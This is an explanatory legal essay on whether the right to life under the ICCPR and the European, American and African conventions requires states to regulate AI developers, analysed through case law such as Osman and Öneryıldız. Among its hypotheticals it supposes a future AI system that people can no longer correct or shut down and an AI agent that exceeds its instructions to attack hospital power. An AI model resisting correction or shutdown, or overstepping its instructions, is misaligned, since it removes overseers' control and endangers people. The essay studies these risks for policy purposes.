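# The right to life and state duties on catastrophic AI risk

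## What does the right to life require of states, and why is it raised for AI?

The right to life is the right not to be killed arbitrarily and to have one's life protected by law. Four major human rights treaties guarantee it, one global and three regional, covering Europe, the Americas and Africa. For decades, courts and expert bodies have interpreted these treaties as both banning arbitrary killing by soldiers and police and requiring governments to protect people from dangers that others create, such as a violent husband or a gang that burns toxic waste near a town.

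Some lawyers now argue that this duty already covers artificial intelligence (AI). They are concerned about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that developing or using an AI system leads to mass deaths, up to human extinction. The argument is attractive because it requires no new treaty. If the argument is right, a state that leaves AI developers unregulated may already be breaching its obligations.

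Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, noted that writing on AI and human rights mostly dealt with subjects like privacy, free expression and discrimination, and that no in-depth research existed on AI and the right to life. Her essay introduces six articles on the subject: two on autonomous weapons, two on space, one on humanitarian aid and one on the supply chains behind AI hardware. Going by her summaries, none discusses private developers whose models might cause mass deaths. Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden have argued that states have a duty to regulate against that danger. The UN's human rights chief issued a warning about AI in September 2026.

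### The four treaty provisions

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR, or the Covenant) is a 1966 United Nations treaty. Under the first paragraph of Article 6, every human being has the inherent right to life, the law shall protect this right, and no one shall be arbitrarily deprived of life. Most of the rest of the article is about the death penalty.

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights opens in almost the same way: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." But while the Covenant uses the open word "arbitrarily", the European text forbids intentional killing and gives a closed list of exceptions. These are the execution of a death sentence (which later protocols rule out for the states that accept them) and force that is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a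 riot.

Article 4 of the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) gives every person the right to have their life respected, requires the law to protect that right, and forbids arbitrary deprivation of life. Article 4 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) says human beings are inviolable and entitled to respect for their life and physical integrity, and it also forbids arbitrary deprivation. It doesn't mention protection by law, so a claimant would have to combine it with Article 1, in which states undertake to adopt legislation and other measures to give effect to the Charter's rights.

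None of these provisions mentions companies, technology or disasters. The argument about AI depends entirely on the few words about protection by law and on the general clauses in which states promise to "ensure" or "secure" the treaty rights. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, gave the fullest interpretation of those words in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The Committee considers that the right to life should not be read narrowly, that a deprivation of life includes foreseeable and preventable harm resulting from an omission, and that a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody has yet died.

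That last point matters for catastrophic AI risk because a claim brought after people have died comes too late to save them. The European Court of Human Rights is more cautious. According to its *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of case law by the Court's Registry, the Court has examined complaints from people whose lives were at risk but who had not been harmed, though only when it was convinced that the threat was serious. One such applicant had heard a man with an axe trying to break down his door. A catastrophe that experts have only predicted is a less immediate threat.

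### Why the duty falls on states and not on developers

These treaties bind states. In *General Comment No. 31* (2004), the Human Rights Committee wrote that the Covenant's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect" as a matter of international law, meaning that one private party cannot invoke them against another. Similarly, a person who fears what an AI company is building cannot take the company to the European Court of Human Rights.

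States can be responsible for failing to protect people from private companies because they have positive as well as negative obligations. A negative obligation is a duty not to violate a right, for example by shooting an unarmed demonstrator. A positive obligation is a duty to take steps to protect the right, including against private parties. The Human Rights Committee explains that a state may violate the Covenant by permitting private harm, or by failing to exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress it. In such a case, the claimant complains of the state's own failure, and the company's conduct is relevant only as the source of the danger and does not become the state's conduct.

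If a state owned or controlled the developer, or used it as an agent, the state might instead be responsible for the harm as its own act, under its negative obligations. The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights (the ESC is the European Social Charter), mentions this possibility in a note but sets it aside because private companies currently do most of the relevant work.

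The handbook is also the plainest official statement that the duty to protect reaches AI companies. It lists what states must provide against rights violations by businesses: mandatory human rights due diligence, effective regulation, and oversight mechanisms throughout the AI lifecycle. It cites no judgment for this list. The cases in the surrounding text concern matters such as pollution, private hospitals and schools, and the AI examples are biased algorithms and opaque decisions. It is settled law in Europe that states have positive obligations over private industry, and it is a fairly safe inference that these obligations extend to AI developers. The handbook does not draw the further inference that they extend to the risk of mass death from a future AI system.

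The Council of Europe notes, citing *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonably available measures that could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. A claimant therefore does not have to prove that the missing measures would have saved anyone.

### What states must do, and how much

The positive obligation to protect life takes several forms, and a claim about AI differs considerably depending on which one the claimant relies on.

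The framework duty requires states to have laws, licensing and supervision that protect the public from dangerous activities. The European Court of Human Rights applies the positive obligation to any activity, public or private, that can endanger life, and has applied it to hospitals, trains, building sites, a playground and deep-sea diving. In its healthcare cases, the Court has held that the duty to regulate includes supervision and enforcement, so that the rules work in practice. It has also held in those cases that it will not assess a deficient framework in the abstract, and that the deficiency must have worked to the detriment of the particular patient. If the Court applied that condition to AI, it would weaken the case of any claimant who sues before an accident.

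The operational duty requires the authorities to take protective action in a particular case when they know, or should know, of a specific risk to life. Under *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about the police, there must be a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person or persons from someone else's criminal acts. The state breaches the duty if the authorities fail to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have avoided that risk. A law that requires developers to test powerful AI models before release would belong to the framework duty. The operational duty would apply if a regulator learned that a named group was using a particular model to prepare an attack on a particular hospital.

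The procedural duty requires states to assess risks, inform the public, and investigate after a death or a life-threatening event. The European Court generally uses "procedural obligation" under Article 2 for the investigation alone, and treats public information as one of the preventive measures that regulation should contain. The Court first required investigations when state agents had killed someone. It has since extended the requirement to deaths and life-threatening injuries from alleged negligence, including medical errors and road accidents. It can find a violation of the duty to investigate even when nobody has complained that the state was to blame for the death.

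These duties require states to make reasonable efforts to protect life, and a state can meet them even if it fails to prevent the harm. The Human Rights Committee calls this standard due diligence. States must take reasonable, positive measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private persons and entities, provided that the measures do not impose disproportionate burdens on the state. The European Court similarly describes the operational duty as an obligation "of means, not of result". In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), it held that its review covers both the authorities' assessment of the risk and the measures they took in response, and that it must judge both by what the authorities knew at the time. A state does not breach Article 2 if it authorised a dangerous activity under sufficient rules and control, and the harm resulted from one person's carelessness or a run of bad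 luck.

In Europe, the duty is further limited by the margin of appreciation, the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights leaves to states in choosing how to comply. The Court has described this margin as wide in "difficult social and technical spheres", and AI is surely one of those. Even a state that failed to apply a measure in its own law may have met its obligation by other means. The Council of Europe handbook argues, however, that the margin shrinks as the threat becomes more serious and "could be significantly limited" where AI systems present serious risks to human rights. The handbook extrapolates this point about AI from earlier judgments, and no court has yet adopted it. Until one does, a claimant probably does better to allege that a state has no working system of control than that it chose the wrong one, such as liability rules instead of licences.

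### Which bodies interpret the treaties, and which of their decisions bind

All four treaties bind the states that have ratified them, but the bodies that interpret them differ in how far they can make a government follow their interpretation.

| Treaty | Interpreting body | Output that binds the state concerned | Output without binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | Human Rights Committee | None | Views on individual complaints; general comments |
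| European Convention | European Court of Human Rights | Final judgments | Advisory opinions to national courts |
| American Convention | Inter-American Court and Inter-American Commission | Judgments of the Court | Advisory opinions; recommendations of the Commission |
| African Charter | African Court and African Commission | Judgments of the Court | Advisory opinions; general comments and recommendations of the Commission |

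The Human Rights Committee is a body of independent experts, not a court. *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights* lists its three main activities as examining states' reports, deciding individual complaints and writing general comments. The Committee can hear complaints only against states that have also joined the Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted together with the Covenant. Its decisions on complaints are called "views". In General comment No. 33 (2009), the Committee said that it does not, as such, act as a judicial body when it considers complaints, but that its views have some important characteristics of a judicial decision. General comments set out what the Committee takes a treaty obligation to mean, and it can write them without a case before it.

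The regional courts can issue binding judgments. Under Article 46 of the European Convention, states undertake to abide by final judgments in cases to which they are parties, and Article 68 of the American Convention and Article 30 of the protocol that created the African Court contain similar undertakings. A judgment formally binds only the state that lost, though other states and later judges treat it as a statement of the law. In advisory opinions, the courts answer questions of interpretation without ruling against a state. Nobody can enforce these opinions as judgments, but they can shape the law considerably, and the Inter-American Court expects national authorities to take its opinions into account.

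The Human Rights Committee extends the duty to protect life to all "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private entities. This wording is the most helpful for a claim about AI, but the Committee has the least power to enforce it. The European Court, whose judgments are binding, has required a real and immediate risk before the operational duty arises.

### Three test cases and the steps of a claim

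"Catastrophic AI risk" covers events that have little in common legally, so it helps to fix on three.

In the pathogen case, someone makes a pathogen with help from an AI model and releases it. In the hospital case, an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions on its own) conducts a cyberattack that cuts power to hospitals, and patients die. In the loss-of-control case, at an unknown future date, a developer builds a system that people can no longer correct or shut down, and mass deaths follow.

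In General comment No. 36, the Human Rights Committee considers that states must do whatever is needed to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading to other states or non-state actors. The Committee chiefly had nuclear weapons in mind, and applying this duty to a commercial AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon is an inference. The Committee also lists "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services" among the disasters for which states should, when necessary, have contingency plans. The facts of the hospital case are close to this example, but the Committee's point concerns preparing for an attack, not controlling whoever builds the attacking system.

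The general comment does not address loss of control. The nearest passage concerns autonomous weapons, which the Committee thinks states should not develop or put into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6. That passage applies to states that deal in weapons and does not cover a private laboratory with a general-purpose system.

Whichever case a claimant chooses, the claim has to pass through the same steps.

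1. The right to life must cover the activity. European case law is broad enough to make this likely for AI development, but no decision has applied it there.
2. The risk must be foreseeable, in the sense that the state knew of it or should have known. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and lawyers disagree about what follows from that.
3. The danger must be near enough, in time and in its connection to particular people. The hospital case can meet this condition once there is a specific threat. For a loss of control at an unknown date it is the hardest condition of all.
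4. The state's measures must be inadequate, judged by reasonable efforts and, in Europe, after allowing for the margin of appreciation.
5. The claimant must be someone whom the court will hear. In Strasbourg that means victim status, the requirement that the alleged violation affects the claimant personally.
6. A court or committee must have power over the state in question and be willing to decide. The United States, where several leading developers have their headquarters, has ratified the Covenant but not the Optional Protocol.

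No international court or treaty body appears to have ruled on this whole chain for AI. Courts have decided most of the steps separately, in cases about other dangers, so a claimant would have to argue by analogy from those decisions.

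## Does the test of a "real and immediate risk" reach dangers without a named victim?

The operational duty would let a claimant demand that a government act now against a particular danger from AI. Its threshold comes from a case about a schoolteacher who shot a family in London, and the wording suits a threat to known people better than a threat to everybody. Judges have since applied the threshold more loosely, but mostly where the authorities could identify a dangerous person or place.

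### Why the claim in Osman failed

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the danger came from Paul Paget-Lewis, a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The headmaster met the police about him several times in the spring of 1987. Paget-Lewis changed his surname to Osman. Over the following months, someone threw a brick through the family's window, burst their car's tyres and smashed its windscreen. In December his car hit a van carrying another pupil, whom he saw as a rival, and he told the driver that in a few months he would be "doing life". The police went to arrest him for criminal damage but did not find him at home. In March 1988 he killed Ahmet's father and wounded Ahmet, then wounded the deputy headmaster and killed the deputy's son. When he was arrested, he asked the police why they had not stopped him, saying he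 had given them "all the warning signs".

The Court found no violation of Article 2, by seventeen votes to three according to the case summary *Osman v. United Kingdom*. It considered what the police could have made of each warning at the time. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness. The vandalism did not threaten anyone's life, and no evidence tied him to it. His more ominous remarks, if he had a target in mind, seemed to concern the deputy headmaster or the other pupil. The Court concluded that there was no "decisive stage" at which the police knew, or ought to have known, that the Osmans' lives were at real and immediate risk. It also doubted that searching his home or detaining him would have achieved anything, and it declined to criticise the police for respecting the presumption of innocence.

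This reasoning weighs against claims based on general warnings about AI. The police in Osman had a named suspect, a named family and a year of reports, and the Court still held that the warnings did not establish a known threat to the lives of that family.

The applicants did win one point of principle. The Court rejected as too rigid the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard of the duty to protect life could breach Article 2. A claimant need only show that the authorities' response to a real and immediate risk fell short of what was reasonable.

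The Court limited the duty because policing is difficult, people are unpredictable, and the authorities have to choose where to use their resources. The duty must not impose "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on them, so not every claimed risk to life requires a response. This limit explains why every element of the test is demanding, from what the authorities knew to what they could have done.

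### From identified victims to society at large

The first requirement the Court relaxed was that of an identified victim. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), bank robbers had shot and killed a passer-by. The gunman was on leave from prison, where he was serving a long sentence for crimes including attempted murder, and an accomplice was serving a sentence that let him out part of the time. Nobody could have known in advance whom they would kill. The Court said that the case concerned "general protection to society" and applied the Osman standard to a risk to members of the public at large.

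The Court still rejected the claim, and was unanimous on this point. It first looked at Italy's system of prison leave. Prisoners had to serve a minimum term, a judge had to assess whether they were dangerous, and few of them absconded or reoffended, according to the statistics. The Court then looked at the decisions to let these two men out. The judges had relied on favourable reports and had nothing before them to suggest a threat to life. The victim would have lived if both men had been in their cells, but the Court held that this was not enough to make Italy responsible.

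Sources disagree about how far *Mastromatteo* extends the operational duty. The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights treats it as an application of the same principles and lists later cases in the same line, including a murder by an off-duty police officer, the murder of a lawyer by her client's mentally disturbed husband, and killings during a large-scale hostage-taking by terrorists. *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens’ Lives?* (Briggs, 2021), a study of European and British case law, describes it as a separate and less strict duty. The judgment supports the Registry's reading, since the Court quotes the Osman standard and then states that the relevant risk is one to the public. But in most of the cases on the Registry's list, the victims were unknown while the source of the danger was a particular person or group, which matters for AI.

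British courts have drawn the limits more explicitly. Briggs reports that an English judge summarised the duty in 2021 as covering an identified individual, a category of individuals (such as the people living beside the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*), or an unidentified class tightly confined to a specific location or dangerous situation. Briggs objects that this leaves out people who share a vulnerability but live far apart, such as homeless people during a winter storm or care home residents during the coronavirus pandemic. He would include them, arguing that the burden on the state would remain modest because the duty requires only reasonable attempts. That argument is good for care homes, where the authorities know which buildings to protect, but weaker for a danger to the whole population, where identifying the people at risk does not help the authorities decide what to do.

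Police may be worried by a suspect's behaviour without being able to identify his future victims. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), which concerned a school shooting, the Court did not apply the Osman test to the pupils but found a breach on other grounds.

### How soon is "immediate"?

British courts, Briggs explains, take an immediate risk to be one that is "present and continuing", which is broader than the ordinary sense of a risk about to materialise. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court held a hospital responsible after a voluntary psychiatric patient at moderate to high risk of suicide was given weekend leave and killed herself. Briggs finds much the same approach in Strasbourg. In *Olewnik-Cieplińska and Olewnik v. Poland* (2019), the European Court accepted that a kidnapped man's life had been at immediate risk for the two years of his captivity.

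This reading gives a claimant limited help. The courts were flexible about when death might come, but in both cases the danger already existed when the authorities should have acted, since the kidnappers had their victim and the patient was ill. An AI model that can already help someone make a pathogen might pose a present and continuing risk in this sense, but a system that nobody has built yet does not, even if experts are confident that somebody will build it.

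An old threat may not meet the test either, even when it concerns one named person. In *Tagiyeva v. Azerbaijan* (2022), an unknown attacker stabbed a well-known writer to death several years after the writer became the subject of a fatwa in Iran. The Registry cites the case among those in which the Court did not find that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk.

The European Court of Human Rights discussed the word "immediate" most carefully in a domestic violence case, *Case of Kurt v. Austria* (2021). The applicant's husband, whom the authorities had barred from the family home, shot their son at his school. He had abused the family for years and, according to LSE's *Kurt v Austria*, already had a conviction for causing bodily harm and making threats. Two earlier judgments had encouraged those who hoped for a looser test. According to Strasbourg Observers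 (2019), a blog on the Court's case law, *Talpis v. Italy* took account of successive episodes of violence within a family, and *Volodina v. Russia* endorsed that approach. Judge Hüseynov went further in a separate opinion, reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, arguing that requiring proof of immediacy did not fit a state's duties in domestic violence cases.

The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, kept the requirement but adapted it. According to 5 Essex's *Kurt v Austria*, a note by a set of London barristers, it held that "immediate" must take account of how domestic violence can recur in cycles that grow more frequent, intense and dangerous. The authorities must also carry out an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment of the risk instead of waiting for the victim to prove it. The applicant nevertheless lost by ten votes to seven (Weinberger, *Kurt v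 Austria*, 2021). The majority did not think the authorities could have discerned a real and immediate risk to the boy's life at the time.

Briggs reads *Kurt* as a return to the orthodox test. This describes the result fairly but understates the change in the law, because the Court accepted that a known pattern of escalation bears on whether a risk is immediate. A claimant could try to apply this to AI by pointing to a series of incidents, each worse than the last, involving the same developer or the same kind of system. No court has accepted such an argument. In domestic violence, the pattern links one perpetrator to the people he has already hurt, whereas a series of AI incidents may have different causes and different victims.

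### Knowledge, causation and the purpose of immediacy

Scholars disagree about why the test requires immediacy. In *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), Vladislava Stoyanova analyses state responsibility through three standards: what the state knew, whether its failure to act caused the harm, and what it could reasonably be expected to do. She discusses immediacy under both knowledge, as part of the level of risk, and reasonableness.

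If immediacy is only a factor in what is reasonable, a danger's remoteness reduces what the state has to do, but its scale could offset that. If immediacy is a condition for the duty to arise, a remote danger requires no operational measures, however many people it might kill. *Kurt* supports the second view. The Registry summarises it as holding that no obligation to take preventive operational measures arises unless a risk is both real and immediate. The Osman formula also contains no reference to the scale of the harm, so a claimant has to meet the same threshold for an AI risk that threatens a million people as for a threat to one schoolboy.

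Briggs, crediting Stoyanova, notes that what a state "ought to have known" is an entirely normative question. A court has to decide how much a responsible state would have found out, and can look at legislation, scientific research, national reports and permit requirements to do so. Briggs thinks courts usually decide this narrowly, considering only the information the authorities held and ignoring what they missed through negligence. The Court has been stricter in some recent domestic violence cases. In *Y and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), it reasoned that the authorities would have recognised the danger if they had carried out a proper risk assessment. If the Court took the same view of AI, a state could not defend itself by saying it was unaware of a risk it had never investigated.

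Scholars also disagree about causation. Briggs would drop it from the operational duty, because the state does wrong by failing to try, whoever created the danger. Laurens Lavrysen, replying to Stoyanova in 2018, thought that it played only a "relatively minor role" in the state's liability. Judge Bonello's opinion in *Mastromatteo* suggests that it can still decide a case. He agreed that Italy had not breached its duty to protect the victim's life, but solely because he could not find a compelling causal link between the state's failures and the death. A developer, a user and a laboratory may each make their own decisions between a government's failure to regulate and a pandemic. A claimant would therefore want to rely on the more generous standard of a real prospect of changing the outcome.

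### The test applied to the three cases

The results in the table are inferences from these judgments, since no court has applied the Osman test to an AI developer.

| Element | Hospital case | Pathogen case | Loss-of-control case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Met once the authorities learn of the plan | Met for a known plotter; arguable if they know only what the model can do | Rests on expert predictions |
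| Real risk | Likely, with evidence of preparations | Likely for a known plotter | Disputed |
| Immediate risk | Likely | Arguable as "present and continuing" once the model is available | Not met while the system does not exist |
| Identified people | Patients of the targeted hospitals | The public at large, under *Mastromatteo* | Everyone |
| Reasonable measures | Warnings, arrests, backup power | Arrests, cutting off the plotter's access | Hard to name any for a particular occasion |

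The test fits the hospital case best. Suppose the police learn that a named group is preparing to use an AI agent against the power supply of three hospitals. They may not know the patients' names, but the patients form a class confined to three buildings, and the police can warn the hospitals and use their ordinary powers against the group. If they do nothing, a claim against the state looks strong. It would probably survive even if the agent went beyond its instructions and nobody intended the attack, because *Rabone* and other suicide cases show that the operational duty no longer depends on a crime by a third party. The claim is much weaker if the authorities know only that AI agents can attack power grids and have no sign of who might use one or where.

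In the pathogen case, the claim depends on whether the authorities know of a particular would-be attacker. If they do, the victims' anonymity should not defeat the claim, because a released murderer who might kill any passer-by poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If they know only that a model would help anyone who asked, neither the attacker nor the victims can be identified, and none of the cases discussed here extends the duty to that situation. The claimant would have to argue that the model itself is the danger, as a leaking tank of gas would be, and that its availability makes the risk present and continuing. That argument is reasonable, but it is really about how the state should control a hazardous product.

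The risk of losing control of AI fails almost every element of the test. Identification matters under Osman because the authorities need to know whom to protect and from whom, and they can know neither when a danger has no date, place or known source. A claimant could argue that she is an identified victim because a risk to everyone is also a risk to her, but that would not give the authorities the information they need. The European Court's later wording for climate cases, which requires a sufficiently ascertainable threat to a specific applicant, does not obviously solve this problem.

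The operational duty also covers only steps within the authorities' existing powers. If parliament has never legislated on AI, officials may have no power to inspect a developer or halt the training of a model, and a court could hardly blame them for not using powers they lacked. A state that had done nothing about AI would then be in a better position under the Osman test than one that had created a regulator and left it idle. A claimant who wants to challenge the lack of legislation itself has to rely on the framework duty.

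## Must states regulate AI developers as they must regulate other dangerous industries?

Under the framework duty, a claimant can challenge the state's rules and supervision without showing that officials ignored a threat from a particular person. The European Court of Human Rights developed this duty largely in cases about disasters that engineers or officials had predicted in writing.

### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

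The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). From the early 1970s, four Istanbul districts dumped household waste on a slope in Ümraniye. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away, but people gradually built homes closer to the site without permission, some just 50 metres from the refuse. In 1991 the Ümraniye district council asked a court to appoint experts, who reported that the tip broke the waste regulations and had no means of preventing a methane explosion.

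The councils that used the tip had the report within three weeks. Three of them, including Istanbul City Council, applied to have it set aside and then let the proceedings lapse. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the councils to fix the problems. When the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court in 1992 to close the tip temporarily, the city council opposed him, pointing out that it had put a redevelopment plan out to tender. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and the refuse buried about ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, nine of them relatives of the applicant, Maşallah Öneryıldız.

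Turkey had safety regulations for rubbish tips, so the Court looked at whether anyone had followed them. It found the regulatory framework defective because the tip had opened and operated in breach of technical standards, and because no coherent system of supervision pushed those responsible to protect the public or coordinate with one another. Turkey argued that clearing a slum and moving a tip were matters of long-term policy. The Court agreed that it should not choose Istanbul's urban policy, but thought a gas-extraction system could have been effective without straining the state's resources. Plans for a better site did not excuse leaving the existing one dangerous. The Court found a separate violation in the way Turkey prosecuted the officials.

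The judgment's most important passage for AI concerns the regulation of dangerous activities. The Court requires regulations suited to the activity's special features, particularly "the level of the potential risk to human lives". They must govern the activity's "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". The Court did not define these terms, but the tip illustrates them. Licensing determines who may open a site, and setting up covers where it is and how it is equipped, for example with gas drains. Operation is the daily running of the site, and supervision is checking on it. Security includes fencing, although the French text has *sécurité*, which also means safety.

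The Court also held that the regulations must compel everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect people, and that the public has a right to information about the danger. The regulations must provide procedures for identifying shortcomings and any errors made by those responsible, and these procedures must take account of the technical side of the activity.

### Mudslides and a reservoir

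The European Court of Human Rights considered a natural danger in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). The applicants lived in Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus that had mudslides almost every year. In August 1999 a mudslide seriously damaged a dam that the authorities had put into operation only that year. A state agency, the Mountain Institute, asked for repairs. It later advised that rebuilding seemed unfeasible for the moment and asked for observation posts to warn the town. It repeated this request eleven days before the disaster. The head of the district administration had also written to the regional prime minister about possible "record losses". Nobody repaired the dam or set up the posts. In July 2000 a week of mudslides killed eight people, according to the official count.

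A Russian court had rejected the residents' claims because the dam was designed for a flow of 500 cubic metres per second and the actual flow had reached 2,000. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation. Even if nobody could have stopped the mud, the authorities could have prepared to warn people and evacuate them. The Court also looked for any alternative policy Russia might have been pursuing and concluded that the authorities "ended up by taking no measures at all" before the disaster.

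The European Court of Human Rights gives states more latitude over weather events, which are beyond human control, than over man-made dangers. A government defending its AI policy should therefore expect stricter review than Russia received over the mudslides. But the Court also stressed that in the mudslide case there was no ambiguity about what work the authorities needed to do, or when, and few people would say the same about AI.

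*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2012, concerned a flood below a reservoir that supplied drinking water to Vladivostok. In June 1999 the head of the state company that ran the reservoir warned the city that rubbish and undergrowth had clogged the river below it. He wrote that if the company had to release water in heavy rain, it might flood an area where more than 5,000 people lived. The city's emergency commission called for a clean-up and a working alarm system, but in July 2001 officials found most of the channel still obstructed. In August, a month's worth of rain fell in one day. The company raised the release from 12 to 167 cubic metres per second, and one applicant waded out of her home through chest-deep water with her 21-month-old son.

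Russia blamed the rain, and the Court accepted that the company had to release the water because the dam might otherwise have burst. But it held that the authorities should have foreseen such releases whatever the weather, and that they had a duty to assess all the potential risks of operating the reservoir and take practical measures against them. Russia also listed several laws, but the Court gave the list no weight because the government had not explained how the laws were relevant or whether anyone had applied them effectively. A government that responds to an AI claim with a list of statutes and strategies could face the same objection.

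The applicants in *Kolyadenko* complained that Russia had put their lives at risk, and the European Court of Human Rights examined this complaint for those who were at home when the flood came. The Court's Registry now says more generally that Article 2 applies to survivors if an activity was dangerous by its very nature and put their lives at real and imminent risk, or if their injuries were seriously life-threatening. People who survive an AI disaster could rely on this rule. It is much less clear that people who merely fear one could, since the applicants in *Kolyadenko* had been in the flood.

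### Asbestos and firearms

Asbestos kills slowly, and governments had decades to learn about the danger. The applicants in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) were former workers at a state-owned shipyard and the family of a colleague, Mr Attard, who had died of a rare cancer associated with asbestos. Malta argued that industry had valued asbestos as a raw material, that its dangers had become known internationally only in the late 1970s, and that the state had legislated in 1987. Malta also pointed out that it had never ratified the International Labour Organization's (ILO) 1986 Asbestos Convention.

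Mr Attard had left the yard in 1974, so the European Court of Human Rights had to ask whether Malta knew, or ought to have known, of the danger by the early 1970s. It observed that international standards usually follow years of preparatory work, so the ILO's adoption of standards in 1986 did not settle when Malta should have known. The Court ruled against Malta, and MaltaToday's *Government left shipyard workers to face asbestos risk since 1970s* reports that the decision was unanimous. Passing a law was not a defence in itself, because the Court also found that the legislation had not protected workers sufficiently between 1987 and the early 2000s, according to MaltaToday's *Legislation failed to protect workers from asbestos*.

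Sychenko (2014) explained in *Occupational Health in the Jurisprudence of the European Court of Human Rights* that the right-to-life violation covered only the worker who had died. Most of his colleagues had plaques in their lungs, but the Court held that the plaques were neither life-threatening nor an inevitable precursor of the cancer. It instead examined their complaints under Article 8, which protects private and family life, and applied much the same test. Someone exposed to a hazard but not yet in mortal danger may have a stronger claim under Article 8.

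*Brincat* is the closest precedent for a government that leaves a hazardous product largely unregulated while the evidence against it accumulates. But the Maltese state owned the shipyard, and public bodies ran the tip in Istanbul and the reservoir in Vladivostok, whereas no European government set up the leading AI developers. This difference may matter, since the Court said in *Öneryıldız* that the duty to act applied "especially" because the authorities had themselves set up the tip and authorised its operation.

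*Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) helps to fill this gap because the danger came from a private person with a gun. In September 2008 a student shot and killed nine fellow students and a teacher at a vocational school in Kauhajoki. The police had licensed his pistol a few weeks earlier. After learning about his internet posts, an officer interviewed him the day before the attack and let him keep the pistol.

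The European Court found, by six votes to one, that Finland had violated the right to life. It found no fault with Finland's firearms legislation and did not think the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to the pupils, but it held that the authorities had a special duty of diligence because any misuse of firearms is so dangerous. Doubts had arisen about the student's fitness to have a gun, and the Court considered that taking it away would have been a reasonable precaution that interfered little with anyone's rights.

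A claimant could argue that an AI regulator has the same duty when it has reason to doubt a developer's safeguards. The argument is attractive because it avoids the threshold in *Osman*. Its weakness is that firearms are made to injure and kill, and that the Finnish police had information about one man and one pistol. The duty in the Finnish case also presupposes that the state already has a licensing system it could have used.

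### Is frontier AI development a dangerous activity?

No court has decided whether developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is a dangerous activity. The right to life would probably apply either way, because the duty to protect life is not limited to dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız*, Turkey objected that so broad a reading could make merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station grounds for a violation. The European Court of Human Rights answered that the contingency of the risk and the status of whoever created it are factors in deciding whether the state is responsible, but do not take the case outside Article 2.

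Calling an activity dangerous therefore affects how much the state must do, because it brings in the five elements and the special emphasis on regulation. The Court has not set a test for which activities are dangerous. To show that waste tips qualified, it cited two Council of Europe conventions on environmental damage, which then had nine and thirteen signatures, and one of which was not yet in force. A claimant could likewise cite the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), which imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Its preamble mentions chemical, biological and nuclear risks as well as problems of control. This is only an inference, but the AI Act is better evidence of a European standard than a convention that few states had signed.

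The best argument against classing AI development as a dangerous activity is that AI models are general-purpose. The same model may write software, summarise a contract and explain a virus, and most of its users are harmless. A rubbish tip produces methane regardless of who uses it, whereas the danger from a model depends largely on what people ask or allow it to do. But asbestos also had many uses, and the Court held that workers needed protection from it without having to condemn shipbuilding. A court could classify AI development as dangerous only when the models have certain capabilities, such as giving expert help with pathogens. That would meet the requirement that rules suit the activity, and it would answer the fear that every chatbot might give rise to a human rights case.

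The Court did not ask whether the tip had exploded before, which weakens opponents' further objection that AI has caused no mass deaths. In *Kolyadenko*, two of the applicants told investigators they had lived in their homes for 41 years, and one of them said it was the first flood on such a scale. But in both cases engineers understood the mechanism. Methane can explode when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air, and too much water in a blocked channel will overflow. In the pathogen and hospital cases, a claimant can try to offer comparable evidence from tests of what a model can do. In the loss-of-control case, nobody can yet specify the conditions under which the danger would arise, so a court would find it much harder to call that risk inherent in the activity.

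The benefits of AI carry little weight in deciding whether it is a dangerous activity. Supplying Vladivostok with drinking water and disposing of Istanbul's rubbish were both necessary, and both still counted as dangerous. Benefits do affect what a court can reasonably demand. In *Öneryıldız*, Turkey objected to demolishing a settlement overnight, and the Court replied that Turkey could have installed gas drains. Testing models before release and protecting them from theft are modest measures like the drains, while a ban on building more capable models is closer to the demolition. A claimant who asks for modest measures is more likely to win.

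A court would probably treat AI development as a dangerous industry if there were good evidence that the models being developed could give substantial help with mass killing. It is an open question whether a court would do the same based on the risk of losing control of a model.

### How current AI laws compare

The AI Act applies in 27 of the 46 states bound by the European Convention. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once the computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Developers must notify the European Commission of such models within two weeks. They must also test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure.

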